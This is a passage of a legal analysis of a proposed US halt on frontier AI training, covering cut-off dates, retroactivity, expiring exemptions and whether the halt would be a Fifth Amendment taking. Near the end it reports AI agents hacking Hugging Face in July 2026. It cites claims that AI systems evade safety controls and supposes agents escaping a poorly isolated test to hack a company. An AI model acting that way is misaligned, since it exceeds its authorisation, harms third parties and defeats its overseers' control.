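Only some of this training would be a response to the law. Frontier developers already train about as fast as their chips and money allow, whereas a landowner can wait to cut a forest. The law would add only the training they do by moving chips from other work. Suppose a company has 400,000 chips and normally uses a quarter of them for large training runs. If it raised that share to three-quarters for six months, it would perform 1.9 × 10^27 operations on those runs instead of 6.3 × 10^26. The chips for the extra 1.3 × 10^27 operations would come from smaller experiments and serving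 customers.

Besides computation, developers need suitable data and time to test their methods on smaller runs, and a hurried run can fail. A company would probably try for one or two excellent models rather than dozens, because customers want the best one. The greater worry is that it would leave out safety testing, which takes time after training has finished and could make the developer miss the deadline.

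The Sanders bill would make this worse because its pause appears to exempt models based on their release date. A company with a finished model would have a strong reason to release it before the law took effect, whether or not its testers were satisfied. A cut-off tied to the end of training would remove that reason, though regulators would then need reliable records of when each run ended. The data-centre bill would stop half-built sites as well as new ones, so an owner would gain a great deal by completing a building before the cut-off but nothing by starting one it could not complete in time.

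### Choosing the cut-off date

Even when a ban takes effect on the day of enactment, firms usually have warning because Congress rarely acts without notice. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* and introduced the Senate version 20 days later. In those 20 days, 100,000 chips could have performed about seven times the threshold amount of computation. After its planned return in January, the bill would still have to go through committees and votes in both chambers. Firms would rush to act before enactment once they began to think the bill might pass.

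The law could instead set the cut-off at the day of announcement, so that models finished between then and enactment receive no exemption. The Clean Air Act similarly counts a plant as new if construction began after the EPA proposed the relevant standard, even if the standard was not yet final. The EPA proposed its first power-plant standards in August 1971 and completed them that December, so a plant begun in October counted as new.

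Most bills fail, so companies should not have to stop lawful work every time a senator announces one. Under an announcement-day cut-off, they probably would not. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and should earn $3 billion. If the developer sees a 10% chance that a law will pass and make the model worthless, it still expects to earn $2.7 billion and goes ahead. It stops only when it thinks the chance is above two-thirds. The cut-off would therefore mostly deter runs started when a ban is likely to pass, which a legislature has most reason to deter.

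A cutoff date before the announcement is much harder to justify. It would apply to firms that had no warning, and it would do no more to prevent a rush than a cutoff on the day of the announcement, because a rule cannot deter training runs that finished before anyone had heard of it. If an old model is too dangerous to use, the legislature should prohibit it for that reason rather than choose an earlier date to cover it.

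The US Constitution permits many retroactive civil laws. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), an executor had used a new tax deduction by buying shares and selling them at a loss to a company's employee share-ownership plan. The sale saved the estate about $2.5 million in tax. A year later Congress closed the loophole and applied the change to past sales. The Supreme Court upheld the change because it was a rational means to a legitimate purpose. The Court also noted that Congress had acted promptly and reached back only a little more than a year. Justice O'Connor wrote separately that a much longer period would raise serious constitutional questions.

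A cut-off set at announcement would probably pass that test if Congress acted within about a year. It may not even be strictly retroactive, since it would govern only what the owner may do with the model in the future. But *Carlton* concerned a tax, and a developer could argue that courts should look harder at a law that destroys a business. Congress would also have to state the earlier date plainly, because under *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) courts presume that a statute does not attach new consequences to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so.

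Criminal law is much stricter because the Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which punish people for acts that were lawful at the time. Congress could not imprison an engineer for a training run that ended before enactment, whatever cut-off date it chose. Courts can also treat a nominally civil penalty as punishment, so the bill's forfeiture of company assets might fail for the same reason if the government applied it to earlier training.

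Under the reasoning in *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a law could probably punish developers for keeping certain weights after enactment if they had time to delete or surrender them. In that case, a man had lawfully bought alcohol for his home before Georgia made possessing it a crime. The Supreme Court held that the state could enforce the new law against him because the offence was continuing to possess the alcohol, which he could have avoided. A law could therefore use an early cut-off date to decide which models are exempt, but begin criminal liability only after enactment and a short period for compliance.

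### Interim caps and exemptions that expire

An interim compute cap would stop the rush by limiting training immediately, while the legislature worked on the full law. New Zealand did something comparable with guns in 2019. Six days after the Christchurch mosque shootings, it reclassified most semi-automatic weapons by an order that took effect the same afternoon, which left dealers almost no time to sell their stock. Parliament passed the permanent ban about three weeks later.

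Acting that fast requires a power the government already has. The export law the US government used against Anthropic's models in June would be a poor basis for a general cap on training. Congress could pass a short bill with only the cap, but it would need the same 60 Senate votes as a longer one. The cap would also have to count all the computation that goes into a model. Otherwise a developer could stop each run just below the limit and continue it later as a separate project.

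Even an immediate order can prompt buying if people doubt that officials will enforce it. In 2016 the Massachusetts attorney general announced that the state's assault-weapons ban already covered many rifles on sale. The National Interest's *Study Suggests that Assault Weapons Bans Led to Increased Sales* reports that gun sales rose in the days that followed. A compute cap would be easier to enforce than a limit on gun sales because few companies can run very large clusters, but inspectors would have to be ready on the first day.

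Exemptions that expire reduce the reward for rushing. If a two-year exemption protects only 36% of a model's total income, as in the earlier example of a 20% annual decline, a rushed model would lose money if its training cost exceeded that share. But the exemption would still favour cheap training runs, and an owner with only two years to earn back its money would use its model as intensively as possible.

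American cities have long used expiring exemptions for buildings and billboards that break new zoning rules. In *City of Los Angeles v. Gage* (1954), a California appeals court upheld an ordinance that gave a plumbing business in a residential area five years to leave. Nash and Revesz similarly conclude that exempting power plants without significant limits creates bad incentives, and that fairness to owners does not justify it. Owners can reasonably ask for time to recover money they spent under the old rules, but this is no reason to protect them for decades.

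Adding an expiry date later is much harder than including one in the original law. *Billboards and Big Utilities*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, describes two Senate bills from 1998 that would have ended the power-plant exemption, one of them within ten years. Neither passed. By then the exemption was almost 30 years old, and the companies that benefited from it had strong reasons to defend it. If Congress exempted existing AI models indefinitely, opponents would probably need 60 Senate votes to end the exemption, whereas if the original law contained an expiry date, the models' owners would need those votes to extend it.

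## When does a government order count as a taking under US law?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying just compensation. A developer that sued over a halt order would have to show first that it owned property the Amendment protects, and then that the order took it. Courts apply different tests to orders that seize property, make it worthless or only restrict its use. A developer that won would normally receive money rather than an end to the halt.

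### Which AI assets are property?

Chips, servers, land and buildings are clearly property. A developer could probably claim its secret model weights as property too, because the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property under the Fifth Amendment in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains why developers protect weights mainly in this way. Copyright requires a human author, and a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents cover only inventions specific enough to define in an application, while most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and know-how.

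Publication ends a trade secret, so Meta has no trade secret in the weights of Llama 3.1. A trade secret is also mainly a right to keep information from other people. Nearly all the cases about taking trade secrets concern disclosure, whereas a halt would stop the owner from using its secret without disclosing it. Those cases therefore strongly support treating weights as property, but they offer little support for the claim that a ban on using them is a taking.

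xAI, the first developer to make a trade-secret claim of this kind, has done badly so far. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, but developers can keep their weights secret. xAI argued that forced publication would take its trade secrets without payment. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. In his order, quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he accepted that details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's complaint too abstract. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors', and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without going to court.

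xAI appealed, and the judges seemed sceptical at the hearing on 18 November, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a win for xAI would not settle whether the law takes its property. A developer suing over a halt should do better on the point that defeated xAI. It could identify the exact file of weights that it had kept secret and show what customers paid to use the model.

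Licences usually do not count as property. In *American Pelagic Fishing v. United States* (2004), a company had spent about $40 million on a factory trawler for Atlantic herring and mackerel and obtained federal permits. Congress then cancelled the permits with a provision aimed at that one ship. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most money claims against the US government, held that the company had never owned a right to fish in federal waters, so the government had not taken any property. Developers can argue today that the case does not cover them because they need no licence to train a model. They would lose that argument under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act once they depended on a charter from the new department.

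Shares are property, so a government that seized them would have to pay for them. But if a halt only lowers the share price, shareholders usually cannot bring a separate claim, because the company itself suffers the underlying loss.

### Contracts that a halt would ruin

Contracts are also property, but their owners rarely win takings claims when a new law makes performance impossible. The leading case is *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923). Omnia had the right to buy a large quantity of steel plate below the market price, but during the First World War the government requisitioned the steel company's entire output for a year. The Supreme Court refused compensation, reasoning that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, which ended because there was no steel left to deliver.

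*Omnia* would be the main obstacle to takings claims by a developer's suppliers and customers. A cloud company might lose a ten-year customer, a chip maker might lose its orders, and a start-up might lose the model its product ran on. In each case the government would have acted on the training or the model, and the contract would have failed as a result. If the government requisitioned chips, it would owe their owner money but probably owe nothing to a developer that had merely reserved computing time on them. A developer that leased the building itself would have a stronger claim, because courts treat a lease of premises as property in its own right.

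The *Omnia* rule is weaker when the government targets the contract itself. In *A&D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014), car dealers claimed that the government had required General Motors and Chrysler to cancel their franchises as a condition of the 2009 bailout. The Federal Circuit declined to reject the claim under *Omnia* at the outset, but it required the dealers to show that their franchises would have been worth something without the bailout. A statute that expressly cancelled compute contracts would therefore be riskier for the government than one that only banned training, even if the ban caused the contracts to fail.

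### Seizure and occupation

The government almost always has to pay when it takes possession of property, however good its reasons and however small the share it takes. Lawyers call this a per se taking, because the court does not weigh the owner's loss against the public benefit.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the rule covers movable goods as well as land. To keep raisin prices up, a federal programme required growers to hand over part of their crop, which in one year was 47%. The Court rejected the government's argument that growers had accepted this in return for being allowed to sell the rest, and held that the government had taken the raisins. It acknowledged that a limit on how many raisins growers could sell might have cost them just as much, and that courts would judge such a limit under a more lenient test. The distinction can look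 arbitrary to an owner who loses the same amount either way, but it gives a legislature that wants to avoid paying compensation a strong reason to prohibit the use or sale of property rather than acquire it.

Occupation can be a taking even when the owner keeps the property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had committed a per se taking by giving union organisers access to farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court made an exception for ordinary health and safety inspections, which would probably cover visits to a data centre to check that nobody was training a prohibited model. The MIRI draft treaty would move large clusters into facilities that governments can monitor, which is closer to a taking. The government could call the move a regulation if the owner chose the site and ran the chips. The move would be much harder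 to defend if officials held the chips in a state building and decided who could use them.

### Total loss of use

A rule that leaves property in its owner's hands can still be a taking if it removes all economic use. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, planning to build houses. Two years later the state prohibited building there, and a trial court found the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that such a total loss requires compensation, unless the owner never had the right to use the land in the prohibited way.

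The opinion is much less encouraging for owners of personal property (anything other than land and buildings). It warns that they should know a new regulation might make their property worthless, because states have traditionally had a high degree of control over commerce. If courts follow that remark, *Lucas* would protect the land under a data centre but not the chips or model weights inside.

Courts disagree on how far the remark goes. The fullest recent discussion is in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), where drug makers challenged an Oregon law that lets a regulator publish their trade secrets when the public interest requires it. The court doubted that the total-loss rule extends to intangible property. It added that the loss would not always be total, because some disclosures would leave a secret with much of its value. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*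 (2002), tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts law that could make them reveal their ingredients. Two appeals judges ruled for the companies but, as Musser recounts, for different reasons. One applied the total-loss rule, reasoning that publication destroys a secret completely. The other thought the rule covered only land and found a taking under the ordinary test.

### The Penn Central test

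Courts judge most restrictions on use by the test from *Penn Central Transportation v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above it, and the city refused in order to protect a landmark. The Supreme Court considered how much the refusal cost the owner, how far it interfered with the owner's investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. It found no taking, because the owner could still use the terminal as before, earn a reasonable return, and transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites.

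The Court has never fixed the weight of each factor, so results are hard to predict, though governments usually win. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit decided all three factors against the drug makers because their industry had long been regulated, their losses would vary with what the state published, and the law was a general programme rather than a physical invasion.

A frontier developer would have a better argument about expectations than a drug maker. It made most of its investments when federal law barely regulated AI models and nobody needed permission to train one. The government would reply that any maker of a powerful new technology should expect regulation, and it would quote the developers' own public warnings. The developer's argument about cost would depend heavily on whether the court compares the loss with the value of one model or of the whole company.

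The character of the order would mostly favour the government, since a halt seizes no property and applies to everyone training above a threshold. But the Supreme Court has often said that the Fifth Amendment exists to stop the government from making a few people carry a burden that belongs to the whole public. A developer could fairly argue that a halt does this, because only a handful of companies can train above the threshold.

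Drug makers are trying to change how courts assess expectations. In a petition to the Supreme Court, their trade association, PhRMA (2026), claims that the Oregon decision means they can never bring a takings claim over their trade secrets. That overstates the ruling, which said that expectations vary with the kind of secret and the reason for publishing it. Scherer (2026) reported in June that the Court had asked the federal government for its opinion on the case. If the Court agrees to hear it, the decision could matter to AI developers, whose industry is increasingly regulated.

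### Five possible orders

The table shows the likely test for each kind of order and an estimate of the owner's chances. It does not cover any argument that the danger of frontier AI excuses the government from paying.

| Order | Likely test | Owner's chances |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training new models | *Penn Central* | Poor |
| Bar on selling existing models | *Penn Central* | Better, but still below even |
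| Destruction of weights | *Penn Central*, or total loss if the court extends *Lucas* | Uncertain |
| Transfer of chips or weights to the state | Seizure, under *Horne* | Strong for chips, fairly good for weights |
| Forfeiture for breaking the law | Usually no takings test | Very poor |

A training ban would destroy the most value, but the developer could claim compensation for little of it. Nobody owns a model that does not exist yet, and courts do not treat the hope of future profits as property in itself. The developer could base a claim only on the ban's effect on things it already had, such as chips and partly trained models. Those might keep some value, because chips have other uses and a partly trained model might find a buyer abroad if export rules allowed a sale.

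A bar on sale would affect finished products, which gives the owner a stronger case. The closest precedent is *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which traders in Native American artefacts could no longer sell objects containing eagle feathers, even if the objects were older than the law. The Supreme Court found no taking because the traders could still keep the objects, give them away or charge people to see them. By the same reasoning, a developer that could still run its model for its own research would have lost only one of its rights. If the law also prohibited running the model, the developer would be left with a file it could not use, and *Andrus* would support the government's position much less.

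An order to destroy weights is the hardest case. The developer would lose the asset completely but the government would gain nothing, whereas in *Horne* the government took the raisins for itself. The federal appeals court for Maryland relied on this difference in *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020). Maryland had banned devices that make rifles fire faster, including those people already owned. The court ruled two to one that the ban was not a taking, partly because the state had not required owners to hand the devices to the government or anyone else.

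Owners can cite an older case in their favour, *Pumpelly v. Green Bay* (1871). A dam had permanently flooded a man's land, and the Supreme Court held that the government could not avoid paying merely because it had ruined the land instead of keeping it. A case in which officials entered a data centre and wiped the disks themselves would be closer to *Pumpelly*, but one in which the developer deleted its own files to comply with a general law would look more like the Maryland case.

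Owners could most easily win a takings claim over an order to hand their property to the state, at least if the property is chips. With weights, unlike raisins, the government can take a copy, leave the original, and argue that the developer has lost nothing. But the value of a trade secret lies in keeping others out, so a government that ran its own service on the copied weights, or gave them to a rival, would probably have to pay. If it kept the copy locked away and used it only for safety tests, a court might find no taking or award very little.

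Forfeiture is different because the government takes the property as a penalty. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the state confiscated a car that a man had used to meet a prostitute. His wife, who owned half of it and knew nothing about his conduct, received no compensation. The Supreme Court held that a government need not pay for property it has lawfully acquired under a power other than eminent domain. A developer that forfeited its chips for training in defiance of a halt could therefore expect no payment, and a lender with a claim on those chips might also go uncompensated unless the statute protected innocent parties.

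The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines limits forfeiture. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller failed to report $357,144 in cash he was carrying out of the country, and the Court ruled that confiscating all of it was grossly disproportionate. The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders bill could face the same objection if the government used it to confiscate a trillion-dollar company's intellectual property over a minor violation.

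### Taking half of the shares

Courts treat acquisition very differently, as a second AI proposal from Sanders illustrates. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would impose an "excise tax" on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI, paid in newly issued shares until the Treasury owned half of each company. A company with one billion shares would have to issue another billion, which would reduce a founder's 10% stake to 5%. If the company was worth $500 billion, the government would acquire $250 billion of it and pay the shareholders nothing. A public commission would vote the shares and appoint directors, who could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit.

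The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that this transfer of shares would be a taking, because shares are private property and seizing half of a house is still seizing property. In his view, calling the transfer a tax makes no difference. If it did, the government could take over any home or business by calling the seizure a tax payable in kind. Somin was responding to a newspaper article in which Sanders outlined the plan, but the bill has the features he objects to.

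The government's best defence is that courts very rarely treat a tax as a taking. Congress can tax a company heavily, and a tax payable in cash would be much safer legally than this bill, which goes well beyond raising revenue by demanding part of the ownership and control of particular companies. Somin admits that the line between a tax and a taking can be hard to draw, but he is probably right that this plan is a taking.

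Issuing new shares could still affect who can sue. In 2008 the government acquired almost 80% of the insurer AIG through newly issued stock, in return for a rescue loan. The Federal Circuit held in *Starr International v. United States* (2017) that AIG's shareholders could not sue over the dilution of their stakes, because any claim belonged to the company. An AI company would therefore probably have to bring the case itself, and it might hesitate once the government had appointed half its board.

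A company that has signed a deal giving the government a stake would struggle to prove that the government took its shares. But Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, doubt that such deals are truly voluntary when the buyer also regulates the seller. They count more than 20 companies in which the Trump administration has acquired stakes.

Somin's argument does not apply to a halt. He says the right response to dangerous AI is to restrict dangerous uses rather than expropriate the companies. A halt would leave the shares with their owners and give the Treasury nothing, so a court would start from *Penn Central* rather than *Horne*.

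### Was the TikTok law a taking?

The TikTok law is the closest recent example of Congress threatening to shut down a major digital product. In April 2024, Congress ordered the app's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell TikTok to an approved buyer or have it banned in the United States. TikTok claimed, among other things, that the law would take its property without compensation.

Marien argues in *TakeTok*, a student comment in a University of Chicago law journal, that the order to sell TikTok would not be a taking. He applies *Penn Central* but gives most weight to the company's expectations. A court should ask whether the government has historically pursued the same aim, and whether this company should have expected it to use these particular means. The United States has long restricted trade for national security reasons, and Marien regards the order as little more than an elaborate import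 ban. He concludes that a foreign company, or an American one that does business abroad, should expect regulation that may go as far as a complete ban.

A federal appeals court also rejected the takings claim in December 2024, on the narrower ground that TikTok had not lost everything because it could still sell assets, including its code, brand and user base. The Supreme Court upheld the law a month later, but it considered only freedom of speech and did not rule on the takings claim.

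Marien's approach would help the government defend a halt, since states have long banned products to protect the public. But his two questions are a proposal for how courts should apply the test, and no court is bound to adopt them. His strongest point concerns foreign ownership, which is irrelevant to Anthropic or OpenAI. ByteDance could also avoid the ban by selling TikTok. Developers could not avoid a halt by selling their models, because a model that is illegal for one American company would be illegal for any American buyer. The government could therefore rely less on the appeals court's reasoning if the halt covered existing models, though developers could still sell their chips.

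### Money, not an injunction

An owner with a takings claim of more than $10,000 against the federal government must generally bring it in the Court of Federal Claims. The owner has six years to sue, and a judge hears the case without a jury. A successful owner receives the market value of what the government took, measured on the day of the taking, plus interest, but usually not the profits it would have made later. The Treasury pays judgments out of a permanent fund, so Congress would not have to approve the money for each one.

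Because that remedy exists, courts will not normally block a federal law as an uncompensated taking. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), reasoning that the Constitution allows takings but requires payment. A halt could therefore stay in force through years of litigation, even if the government eventually lost. The right to sue comes from an older law, not from the statute that imposes the halt.

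State laws are more vulnerable to being struck down. The court in *Philip Morris* struck down the Massachusetts statute because, as Musser explains, it gave the tobacco companies no way to claim compensation. Congress would create the same risk if it barred developers from suing for payment. Owners can also sometimes defend themselves against a penalty by arguing that the government's demand was a taking. When the government fined the Horne family for refusing to hand over their raisins, the Supreme Court let them challenge the fine directly instead of paying it first and suing afterwards. A developer that refused to surrender its chips might try the same argument, although the Hornes relied partly on the special procedures of agricultural law.

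Suing early can make a takings claim harder to prove. The Oregon drug makers sued before the state had published any secrets, so they had to show that every possible publication would be a taking, and they failed. A developer would do better to wait until an order applied to it and then prove what it had lost.

A developer that wanted to stop the halt would need a different argument, such as that an agency had exceeded its powers, and would make it in an ordinary federal court. Pursuing both cases is difficult because the Court of Federal Claims cannot accept a money claim while a suit over the same facts is already pending elsewhere. A takings claim also assumes that the government acted with authority, so a developer could not base one on the argument that the order was unlawful. That would have been a problem for Anthropic if it had sued over the suspension of Claude Fable 5, since the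 best objection to that order was that export law did not authorise it.

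## Does the danger of frontier AI excuse the government from paying?

A government that faced takings claims over a halt could argue that ownership never includes a right to injure other people, so a law that stops an injurious use takes no property. If a court accepted this for frontier AI, it would not need to weigh the *Penn Central* factors, and the size of the developers' loss would not matter. The Supreme Court was very receptive to the argument between the 1880s and the 1920s but has been more cautious since.

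### Breweries, brickyards and cedars

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, when brewing was legal. Three years later the state's voters prohibited alcohol. The ban cut the value of his building and equipment from $10,000 to at most $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing. Kansas had only forbidden a use that its legislature considered harmful to health, morals or safety, and the Court did not ask whether Mugler's own beer had hurt anyone. The state had not taken the brewery for its own use, and Mugler could still sell it or use it for something else.

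The owner in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915) lost much more. He made bricks on eight acres of clay that he had bought when they were outside Los Angeles. The city grew around him and banned brickmaking in the area because of the smoke and dust. By his account, the land was worth $800,000 as a brickyard and $60,000 for other purposes, a fall of more than 92%. The Court upheld the ban even though the brickyard was there before the neighbours.

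The cedars in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) were dangerous only because apple trees grew nearby. Virginia ordered landowners to cut down ornamental cedars carrying a fungus that did the cedars little harm but ruined apple trees within two miles. The owners received $100 towards the cost of felling and could keep the timber, but the state paid nothing for the standing trees or the estate's lost value. The Court held that a state that had to choose between two kinds of property could save the one worth more to the public, and said it did not need to decide whether the cedars were a nuisance in the traditional sense.

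*Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries* (1919) is closer to a halt on frontier AI development because it concerned a national ban on an existing stock of goods. Ten days after the armistice of November 1918, Congress banned the sale of spirits for drinking in the United States, effective the following 30 June. A company with whisky in its warehouses claimed compensation. The Court rejected the claim, noting that the government had not taken the whisky for itself and that owners had seven months and nine days to sell it.

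The Court did not treat the notice period as essential. Three weeks later, in *Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920), it ruled against a brewer whose weak beer Congress had banned with immediate effect. The Court accepted that the beer might not intoxicate anyone, but held that Congress could ban it anyway because officials would struggle to enforce a ban on strong drink if similar weak drinks stayed on sale. The same reasoning justifies a compute threshold, which would also stop some harmless models.

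The Court soon set a limit in *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922), when it struck down a state law that forbade mining under houses where the ground might collapse. The coal company had sold the land above the mine but expressly kept the right to remove the coal. Justice Holmes wrote that a restriction becomes a taking if it goes too far, and that the company could have protected the residents by warning them. An AI developer would similarly argue that stricter testing could protect the public without a halt.

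### How *Lucas* narrowed the argument

In *Lucas*, the Court objected that a legislature can describe almost any restriction as preventing harm. For example, it could describe a ban on beach houses as preventing storm damage, even if the ban also gives the public a nature reserve at the owner's expense. The Court therefore held that when a rule removes all economic use of land, the government avoids paying only if property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. A nuisance is an activity or condition that unreasonably interferes with other people's health, safety or use of their property.

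One of the Court's examples suits AI unusually well. If the owner of a nuclear plant discovers that it stands on an earthquake fault, the state could order its removal without compensation, even if the land had no other profitable use, because nuisance law never allowed anyone to run a reactor there. The same would be true even if nobody knew about the fault when the company built the plant. The government could argue that a newly discovered danger in a model should have the same effect.

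The Court also wrote that if similar owners have long engaged in a use, the law has ordinarily permitted it, although new knowledge can change this. The government must identify the existing rule it relies on. When *Lucas* returned to the South Carolina courts, the state could not find one. It paid more than $1.5 million in a settlement that gave it the two lots. It then sold them for house building, which weakened its claim that houses there were harmful.

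Congress could not avoid this requirement just by declaring frontier AI a nuisance in the halt statute. The exception depends on limits that already existed, and the Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that a new restriction does not become such a limit merely because the land is later transferred to a new owner. This reasoning would not help the owner of a model trained in violation of the halt, who would never have had a right to build it.

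After *Lucas*, *Mugler* and *Hadacheck* still apply to partial losses. Developers will usually keep chips, buildings and other valuable assets, and courts may not apply the total-loss rule to weights. For most claims, therefore, the danger of AI would count in the government's favour under *Penn Central*, as part of the character of its action, but would not decide the case alone. A developer that persuaded a court to treat its loss as total would have a stronger claim, and the government would then have to prove a nuisance under older law to avoid paying.

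The nuisance argument could also matter if the government took possession of chips or weights. In *Cedar Point*, the Court said that even a physical intrusion is not a taking if it stays within long-standing limits on ownership, such as the power to abate a nuisance. A government that could prove a nuisance might therefore seize the dangerous property without paying. The argument would be much weaker if the government then used the chips for its own research.

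### Public necessity

A separate rule allows the government to destroy property in an emergency, even if the owner has done nothing harmful. The traditional example is a fire brigade that pulls down a house to stop a fire from spreading. In December 1941, the American army blew up oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The government paid for the fuel and vehicles the army had used or destroyed, and in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that it did not have to pay for the terminals. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that the public should bear a loss that one owner suffered for everyone's benefit.

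Modern courts require a real emergency before they excuse the government from paying. In *TrinCo Investment v. United States* (2013), the Forest Service had lit fires to contain a wildfire in California and burned timber that its owner valued at about $6.6 million. The trial court dismissed the owner's claim on grounds of necessity. The Federal Circuit revived it because the government had not yet shown that the danger was imminent or that it needed to burn this timber.

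The necessity defence would protect officials who wiped a server while the model on it was attacking a hospital, but it would be a poor defence for a permanent ban that Congress had debated for months. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not discover this until days afterwards, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. The government would have had a strong claim to necessity for an order to shut down those agents during the attack, but not for an order in November to stop all frontier training.

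### Bump stocks

A bump stock is a device that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. A gunman used bump stocks to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017. The federal firearms agency then reinterpreted the existing ban on machine guns to include bump stocks, and gave owners until March 2019 to destroy or surrender theirs without compensation. The agency estimated that Americans owned as many as 520,000.

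In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), an owner and a dealer sued for payment. The trial court dismissed the case because the government had used its police power. The Federal Circuit also ruled against them, but on a narrower ground. Congress had let the agency interpret the 1986 ban on new machine guns, so anyone who bought a bump stock after that year did so at the risk that the agency would find it illegal. The plaintiffs therefore never had a secure right to keep theirs.

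*McCutchen* helps a government defending an AI halt less than its result suggests, because no comparable federal ban existed when developers trained today's models. It would help much more once a law like the Sanders bill had created a department with the power to define prohibited systems, because developers who trained models after that would know the department might later prohibit them.

The Supreme Court has also undermined much of the basis for the Federal Circuit's decision. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), it held that a bump stock is not a machine gun and that the agency had exceeded its authority. The 1986 ban had therefore never limited the owners' rights in the way the Federal Circuit assumed. The owners may still not be paid, because a takings claim requires an authorised government act.

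*Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* reached the same result without an older ban to rely on. Judge Richardson, in dissent, thought the majority gave too much weight to who ended up with the devices. In his view, a law that forces people to give up possession of their property resembles the seizure of raisins in *Horne*, whether the property goes to the state or is destroyed. A developer ordered to delete its weights could use his argument.

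Courts more readily reject takings claims when owners can make their property lawful and keep it. In *Association of New Jersey Rifle & Pistol Clubs v. Attorney General* (2018), a federal appeals court upheld a ban on gun magazines that hold more than ten rounds. It found no taking, partly because owners could modify a magazine to hold fewer. A law that let developers remove prohibited capabilities and keep selling the model would be easier to defend for the same reason, if the removal worked.

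### Healthy turkeys and infected hens

Two decisions about poultry disease may be better guides because they come from the Federal Circuit, whose rulings bind the court that would hear claims over a national halt. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), bird flu broke out near a Virginia couple's turkey farm, and a federal quarantine stopped them from shipping the hatching eggs they produced. Their birds were healthy, but they had to sell the flock for meat and lost about 77% of its value. The court upheld an award of compensation.

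*Rose Acre Farms v. United States* (2009) arose after investigators traced salmonella outbreaks to three of the company's egg farms. The government stopped the company from selling eggs from infected hen houses as fresh, so it had to sell them for pasteurisation at a lower price. A trial judge awarded the company more than $5 million, but the Federal Circuit reversed the decision. The loss was only about a tenth of the eggs' value, and the restriction protected people from a disease linked to the company's own farms.

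The size of the loss explains part of the difference, but the source of the danger matters too. A developer whose agents had repeatedly broken into other companies' computers would resemble Rose Acre. A developer with no such record, covered by a halt only because it trained above 10^25 operations, could compare itself to the Yanceys. So could a cloud company whose chips are harmless until someone trains a dangerous model on them. *Miller* is the government's best answer, since the cedars also did no harm by themselves, but *Yancey* is more recent and involved the federal government.

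### Must the harm be proven?

A legislature needs much less evidence to justify a halt than to avoid paying for one. Under *Mugler*, and largely under *Penn Central*, courts accept a reasonable judgement that an activity is dangerous even if experts disagree. The government would have to prove more to use the exception in *Lucas*, namely that a court could have stopped the activity under law that existed before the halt.

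Courts can sometimes stop a nuisance before it injures anyone. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company had buried toxic waste at a site partly above an abandoned coal mine. It had state permits, and the waste had not yet escaped. The Illinois Supreme Court still ordered the company to close the site and dig up the waste, because a future release was highly probable. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought that the required probability should fall as the possible harm becomes more severe.

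His approach would greatly strengthen the case against AI. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million people amounts to an expected 10,000 deaths, far more than most nuisances could cause even if the harm were certain. But his opinion was a concurrence in one state's court, and the majority required a high probability of harm. The estimate would also be hard to defend. Geologists could study the ground at Wilsonville and predict how the mine would collapse, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

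Smaller harms from AI are much better documented than the risk of human extinction. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence that AI systems evade safety controls credible but regards the claims about extinction as speculative. He also points out that people can manage the risks of aircraft and medicines without predicting those risks perfectly, so a developer that doesn't fully understand a model may still be able to control it.

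A judge could therefore find that some existing AI activity is already a nuisance without finding that all frontier training is. If agents escape from a poorly isolated test and hack a company, law that predates the ban plausibly forbids running that kind of test, but it may still allow training the next model in a secure building. The *Lucas* exception would cover only what that earlier law prohibited, and a national halt would prohibit much more.

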